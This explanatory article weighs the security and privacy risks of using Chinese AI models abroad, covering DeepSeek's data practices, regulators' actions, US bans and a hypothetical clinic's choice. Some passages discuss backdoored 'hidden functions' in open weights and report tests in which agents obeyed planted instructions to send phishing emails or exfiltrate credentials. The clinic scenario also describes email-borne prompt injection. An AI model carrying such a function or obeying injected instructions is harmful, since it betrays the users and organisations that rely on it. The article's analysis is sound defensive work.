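Hiding a function in public weights is risky. Researchers can examine downloaded copies years later with better tools, and if they found the function, foreign customers would lose trust in the developer and probably in other Chinese companies. Chinese companies and government offices may also run the same weights, so a foreign agency that discovered the function could use it against China.

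The operator of a hosted service could alter the model for a single customer and change it back the same day, or an agency could ask the operator for the customer's records. If someone already sends data to a Chinese service, a function hidden in public weights would give the agency little that it could not get more easily through the service.

A hidden function would be most useful against an organisation that refuses to send data to China but runs a Chinese model on its own machines, such as a power company or a defence ministry. An agency might value access to such a target more than the trust of foreign customers, especially since the developer would suffer most of the commercial damage. The agency could also hope that outsiders would mistake the function for an accident. If Qwen's attempt to reach Beijing had been deliberate, Alibaba could have blamed it on sloppy training, as many researchers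 already had.

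## What should foreign users assume?

Foreign users should assume that Chinese agencies could obtain anything they send to an AI service run from China, and that nobody would tell them. If a company outside China hosts the same model, or users run it themselves, the developer no longer receives their data, but the model still behaves as it was trained to. If the model can open files and use tools, users should also consider what it might do by mistake or on a stranger's instructions.

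These are planning assumptions, not findings about what the state has done. The public record contains no confirmed demand for a foreign user's chats or hidden function, but either could go unnoticed, so the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring.

| How someone uses the model | Who can reach the data | Who can change the model | What behaviour comes with it | What the user can check |
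|---|---|---|---|---|
| App or API run from China | The operator, and Chinese agencies through it | The operator, at any time and without notice | Habits in the weights, plus the operator's filters and hidden instructions | The answers and the privacy policy, but not stored records or state demands |
| Same model hosted by a company elsewhere | The host, and the government it answers to | The host; the developer only by releasing a new version | Habits in the weights, plus anything the host adds | The host's owner, server location and contract; the model version, if the host discloses it |
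| Weights on one's own machines | The user, and anyone who breaks in | The user | Everything in the weights, including any hidden function | The files, the network traffic and the answers to repeated tests |
| Product that does not name its Chinese model | The seller and its suppliers, whom the user may not know | The seller or its host | Some of the original model's habits, altered by later training | Very little, unless the seller answers questions |
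| Agent with access to files and tools | Anyone in the row that matches where it runs, plus anyone the agent sends data to | Same as for the model it runs on | Actions as well as answers, including obedience to planted instructions | Its permissions, its logs and its outgoing connections |

A product can belong in more than one row. For example, a travel company's booking agent might run on a renamed version of Qwen in an Irish data centre.

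### What happens to data sent to DeepSeek

DeepSeek now states openly that it keeps users' data in China. It did not mention where the data went in its privacy policy of December 2024. In February 2025 the company added a section for European users acknowledging that its servers are in China, and since December 2025 it has told users worldwide in the policy that it will "directly collect, process and store" their personal data there. Christakis, a law professor, gives these details in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an account of how regulators responded in the service's first year.

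The data include chat history, device details and typing patterns, according to the policy as it stood in early 2025. That year the security company Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. The US House select committee on China cited this as evidence of spying, although nobody has confirmed how much data takes that route. Chinese intelligence agencies would hardly need a secret connection, since they can ask DeepSeek for the records on its servers.

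Carelessness can expose the same records to criminals. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines, including chat histories and API secrets.

#### Italy, South Korea and Germany

Italy's data protection authority took 72 hours to ban DeepSeek's service in January 2025, and the ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek initially claimed that European law did not apply to it, but every European authority that considered the claim rejected it. The law requires a representative in the EU, and DeepSeek appointed one only in late May 2025, after Greek regulators had taken action.

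In South Korea, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had failed to meet the country's privacy rules and voluntarily suspended its service. It gave users a way to keep their data out of training and stopped sending data to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. The service resumed within ten weeks. Christakis links this cooperation to the Korean regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

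In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner said that DeepSeek was transferring personal data to China without adequate protection, and warned that the Chinese authorities could access it. The commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both companies declined to remove it.

Christakis shares the commissioner's concern but doubts the legal argument. The EU's rules on data transfers cover a company in Europe that sends data abroad. But DeepSeek collects data directly from users, and guidelines from the EU's own data protection board give almost exactly this case as an example of what is not a transfer. DeepSeek would still need a lawful reason to process the data, and would have to keep them secure and answer users' requests about them. He thinks regulators would do better to enforce those duties.

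The regulators Christakis describes objected to where users' data went, what DeepSeek told people and who could legally demand access. Christakis describes no finding that a Chinese agency had read a user's chats. A US official's 2025 claim that DeepSeek had shared user information with China's surveillance network remains unverified.

The orders also had little effect on DeepSeek's growth. Its downloads rose 960% during the period of greatest regulatory pressure, and it still offered Europeans no way to keep their data outside China. Regulators have not been able to change the service, so Europeans who object to storage in China have to avoid it.

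### Running the model outside China

A developer doesn't receive users' data from a model hosted elsewhere, which critics of Chinese AI sometimes overlook. When the House investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models began in spring 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the select committee on China, said that Chinese developers could give the state "data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. But if Airbnb uses Qwen only through American providers, as it says, Alibaba collects no data from that use.

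The host's ownership matters as well as the location of its servers. Lawyers disagree about whether China's intelligence law applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary that runs the service from Frankfurt, but the head office in China may have access to the records in any case. A user who uses a marketplace should choose a particular host, since the marketplace might otherwise send requests to the developer's own servers.

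Users who run the weights themselves don't have to trust a host, but they still rely on the files they download being safe. Model files often come with small programs, and the official settings for DeepSeek's R1 required users to let the download run its own code, according to the security company HiddenLayer. Another company, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but it found unsafe versions adapted by other people, some of which could run arbitrary code when loaded. A user can reduce this risk by taking the files from the developer's official page, comparing checksums and refusing file formats that can contain programs.

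These precautions protect the computer from a malicious download, but they do not change the model's behaviour. The refusals that the Oversight Board found in DeepSeek on American cloud services would also appear on a private server, as would any hidden function. Christakis therefore accepts that self-hosting keeps data from going to China, but not that it makes the model safe. Self-hosting may be enough for a company that only wants to summarise its own sales reports.

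### Products that do not name their model

A customer may use a Chinese model without choosing to. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a programmer could not learn this from the name Composer. The programmer's code goes to Anysphere and its suppliers, so Moonshot would receive it only if it were one of those suppliers.

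A buyer can learn more about a model's origin by asking the seller than by asking the model. Language models often misstate their own origin, and the seller can instruct them what to say. The buyer can ask the seller in writing which base model the product uses, who hosts it and whether the seller will give notice before changing either.

Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many US federal contractors must now make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek products, or anything built with them, in their government work. They have three business days to report anything they find. A private buyer could write a similar duty into a contract.

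### Agents with access to files and tools

Users of an agent have to worry about what the model does as well as what it writes. In CAISI's 2025 tests, which used downloaded weights, malicious instructions made agents based on DeepSeek's V3.1 send phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while GPT-5 never did. R1-0528 tried to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the American models, as Christakis recounts. A stranger can carry out such an attack without help from the developer or the Chinese state, by putting the instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

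These models are now old, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's later tests. Users should still assume that some attacks will succeed, because even the best American models have failed some tests.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash, an American food delivery company that uses Chinese models, told the House committees it treats everything the models receive, produce or propose to do as "untrusted". The company checks model files cryptographically, permits only secure file formats and relies on several overlapping safeguards. For an agent, the equivalent would be giving it access only to the folders it needs, blocking outgoing connections by default and having a person approve payments or messages.

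These limits would also help against a hidden function for sending files out. They would help less against one that wrote subtly flawed code, because the harm would begin when somebody installed that code. Code for an important system needs a separate security review, whatever country the model comes from.

### The House committees' case against dependence

On 20 November 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, Republican chairmen of House committees, published the results of their investigation, which they announced in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The announcement's title accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

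In the foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models would be harder to remove than equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

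In June, CNAS, an American think tank, made the related argument that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). For users who already have a model's weights, that leverage mostly concerns future versions, which the developer could restrict to paying customers.

The committees' fifth finding is that Chinese models may behave in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren, who writes about cybersecurity for Lawfare, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and suspects the finding applies to any AI system. The warning gives companies little to act on, but a Chinese developer would be poorly placed to refuse if the state ordered it to plant something in a model, which is a reason to test Chinese models more thoroughly.

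Uren supports the committees' proposal for a national programme to build American open-weight models. He argues that American companies will keep using Chinese models until they have a good alternative, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

#### Risks that do not come from the duty to assist

The committees discuss several other dangers along with the influence of Chinese law. Users should consider each danger separately, because they affect different people and different precautions help.

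Distillation means training a model on the output of another. In September the NSA and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of doing this to American models on a large scale, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). If the accusation is true, the distillation harms the American developers but makes a user's data in Lisbon no less safe. It could still affect that user indirectly. The US Treasury Secretary said in July that Washington might sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing technology this way, and sanctions could stop American hosts from offering those companies' models.

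Weak safeguards are another risk. The chairmen warn that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. People can retrain any open-weight model, including an American one, so this risk comes from publishing the weights.

Criminals can also use the models against people who have never installed them. The chairmen cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from a bank's own computers would not protect it from such an attack. The bank would need to fix its software flaws faster.

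#### Replies and objections

China's embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances" and promised to defend Chinese companies' rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The embassy was responding to the administration's idea of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and it has not addressed each risk individually. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

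The Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* reported in July 2026 that Silicon Valley was also "overwhelmingly" resisting proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. Banning weights would be a blunt way to protect data, because it would cover copies on companies' own servers, while the more obvious risk comes from services run from China.

The chairmen accepted part of this argument. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they acknowledged that Chinese models are cheaper and more customisable, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that their November recommendations include banning the models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from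 sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring buyers from using federal cybersecurity grants to purchase them.

At least one company is reconsidering its use of Chinese models even though no ban requires it to. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor did not claim to have found a security flaw. It may also have a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, bought it in August.

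### Government bans now in force

The broadest American ban applies to civilian federal agencies, which may not buy DeepSeek products and must remove those they have. The Department of Homeland Security made the order public on 19 October 2026, although most accounts date it to 24 July. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions for critical needs, and the department will review the order every year, as NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* explains.

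Other American restrictions are older. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek in January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices. In December 2025, Congress restricted its use in intelligence systems, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. States including New York, Texas, Tennessee and Virginia have their own limits, and other countries, including Australia, have barred DeepSeek from government devices. Italy's ban is unusual because it applies to the service offered to the public.

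Most of the federal order's reasons concern data. The department cites DeepSeek's servers in China, the state's legal powers over companies there, and the personal details the service collects at sign-up. These are good reasons to keep civil servants off the app, but they do not explain why agencies are barred from running the weights on an isolated machine. The department adds that the models "may contain malware", but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the weights.

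A wide ban may still be practical for a government, because checking how each supplier has set up its model would take far more work than excluding them all. But the order names only DeepSeek, while Alibaba and Moonshot are subject to the same Chinese laws. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. A company outside government should not treat the order as a judgment on whether DeepSeek's weights are safe, or the omission of Alibaba's Qwen as approval.

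### China's warnings about foreign models

Chinese users receive similar warnings about American models. On 8 June 2026 the MSS published a notice about relay services, which give developers in China access to models such as Claude and GPT that their makers do not officially offer there. The ministry warned that some relay operators kept users' data without adequate encryption and that the data could leak or be sold (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). It advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

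This is sound advice for a user in any country, since a relay operator can read whatever passes through its servers. The notice mainly concerned careless or dishonest intermediaries, and Jiang's account of it does not mention secret orders from the US government to Anthropic or OpenAI. The ministry also has an interest in giving this advice, because developers who followed it would move to platforms that the Chinese authorities can supervise more easily.

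*China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the MSS minister, Chen Yixin, singled out Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber when he warned about American models in September, but gave no example of an attack. Like the House chairmen concerned about Zhipu, Chen fears what someone could do with a rival country's model. That danger would exist even if the developer had never received an order from its government.

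### Assumptions for any foreign supplier

Much of the advice for users of Chinese models applies to all foreign AI services. The operator can usually read what a customer sends, change the model without notice and receive a government demand that it is not allowed to disclose. A German company that moves from DeepSeek's app to the same model on an American cloud service therefore replaces possible access by China's Ministry of State Security with possible access by American agencies.

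Any foreign supplier may also become unavailable, as Washington's June order to Anthropic and China's draft export rules both suggest. A company that depends on a model should know which alternative it would use and how long switching would take. If it uses open weights, it should keep its own copy of them.

With suppliers under Chinese law in particular, foreign users should assume that the company cannot realistically contest an intelligence demand and that content rules may have made its model unreliable on Chinese politics. A newsroom should not rely on such a model for background on Xinjiang, even if it runs the model on its own computers.

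The risk depends on who the user is. A florist in Porto who asks DeepSeek's app to write an advertisement reveals little that an intelligence agency would want. A Uyghur exile would take a serious risk by typing a relative's name into the same app. A Taiwanese ministry has reason to worry even about a model it runs on its own machines, because it is a target that might justify the expense and risk of hiding a function in the weights. An American activist who criticises Washington might reasonably prefer a service beyond the reach of US agencies, though not for anything that would also interest China's Ministry of State Security.

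### A European clinic chooses

A hypothetical eight-doctor clinic in Ghent wants a model to turn consultation notes into referral letters. It is choosing between DeepSeek's app, a DeepSeek model hosted by a European-owned cloud company, and the same model running on a server at the clinic.

The app is the easiest to start using, but the clinic should rule it out for patients' data. Unlike a private person, who gives data directly to DeepSeek by typing into the app, the clinic would be a European organisation sending its patients' data to a company in China, which probably counts as a transfer under the EU's rules. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so the clinic would need other safeguards, but no contract could make DeepSeek disclose a secret intelligence demand.

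Suppose one patient is a Uyghur activist being treated for depression. A doctor could leave out his name, but his age, home town and medical history might still identify him. If the MSS obtained the notes, neither he nor the clinic would find out. The doctors could still use the app for text with no personal data, such as a poster about flu vaccination.

With the European host, the notes never reach DeepSeek. The clinic's contract should require the host to use the notes only for the clinic's letters, delete them afterwards and give notice before changing the model. The clinic should also ask who owns the host and whether it uses subcontractors. The host could still read the notes, and its own government could demand them, but the clinic would have the protection of European law and courts.

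The model would still behave as it was trained to. This may never affect a letter about a knee operation, but CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Tibet. The clinic could check for a similar effect by writing 50 invented sets of notes, changing only the patient's origin, and comparing the letters for missing diagnoses or wrong doses. Whatever the result, a doctor should read each letter before sending it.

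Running the model on the basement server would keep the clinic's notes away from every outside company. The clinic could download the weights from DeepSeek's official page, verify the files and block the server's outgoing connections. But it would also have to install security updates, make backups and control who can log in. If its only technical support is someone who visits once a week, ordinary criminals may threaten the records more than any intelligence agency. The largest DeepSeek models also need hardware that a small clinic is unlikely to buy, so it might have to use a weaker one.

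The European host is the best of the three options for this clinic, though a large hospital with its own security team might reasonably run the weights itself. The clinic should ask the host what a non-Chinese model would cost. If that model writes equally good letters for about the same price, the clinic has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty.

Six months later, the clinic's software supplier offers to turn the model into an agent that reads incoming email, opens patients' files and books appointments. A stranger could then send an email containing hidden instructions to forward a patient's records. This could happen whether the model runs on the European host or the basement server, and whichever country it comes from. The clinic could accept a more limited agent that sees the email and the calendar but not the medical records, and suggests a time for the receptionist to confirm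 with the patient.
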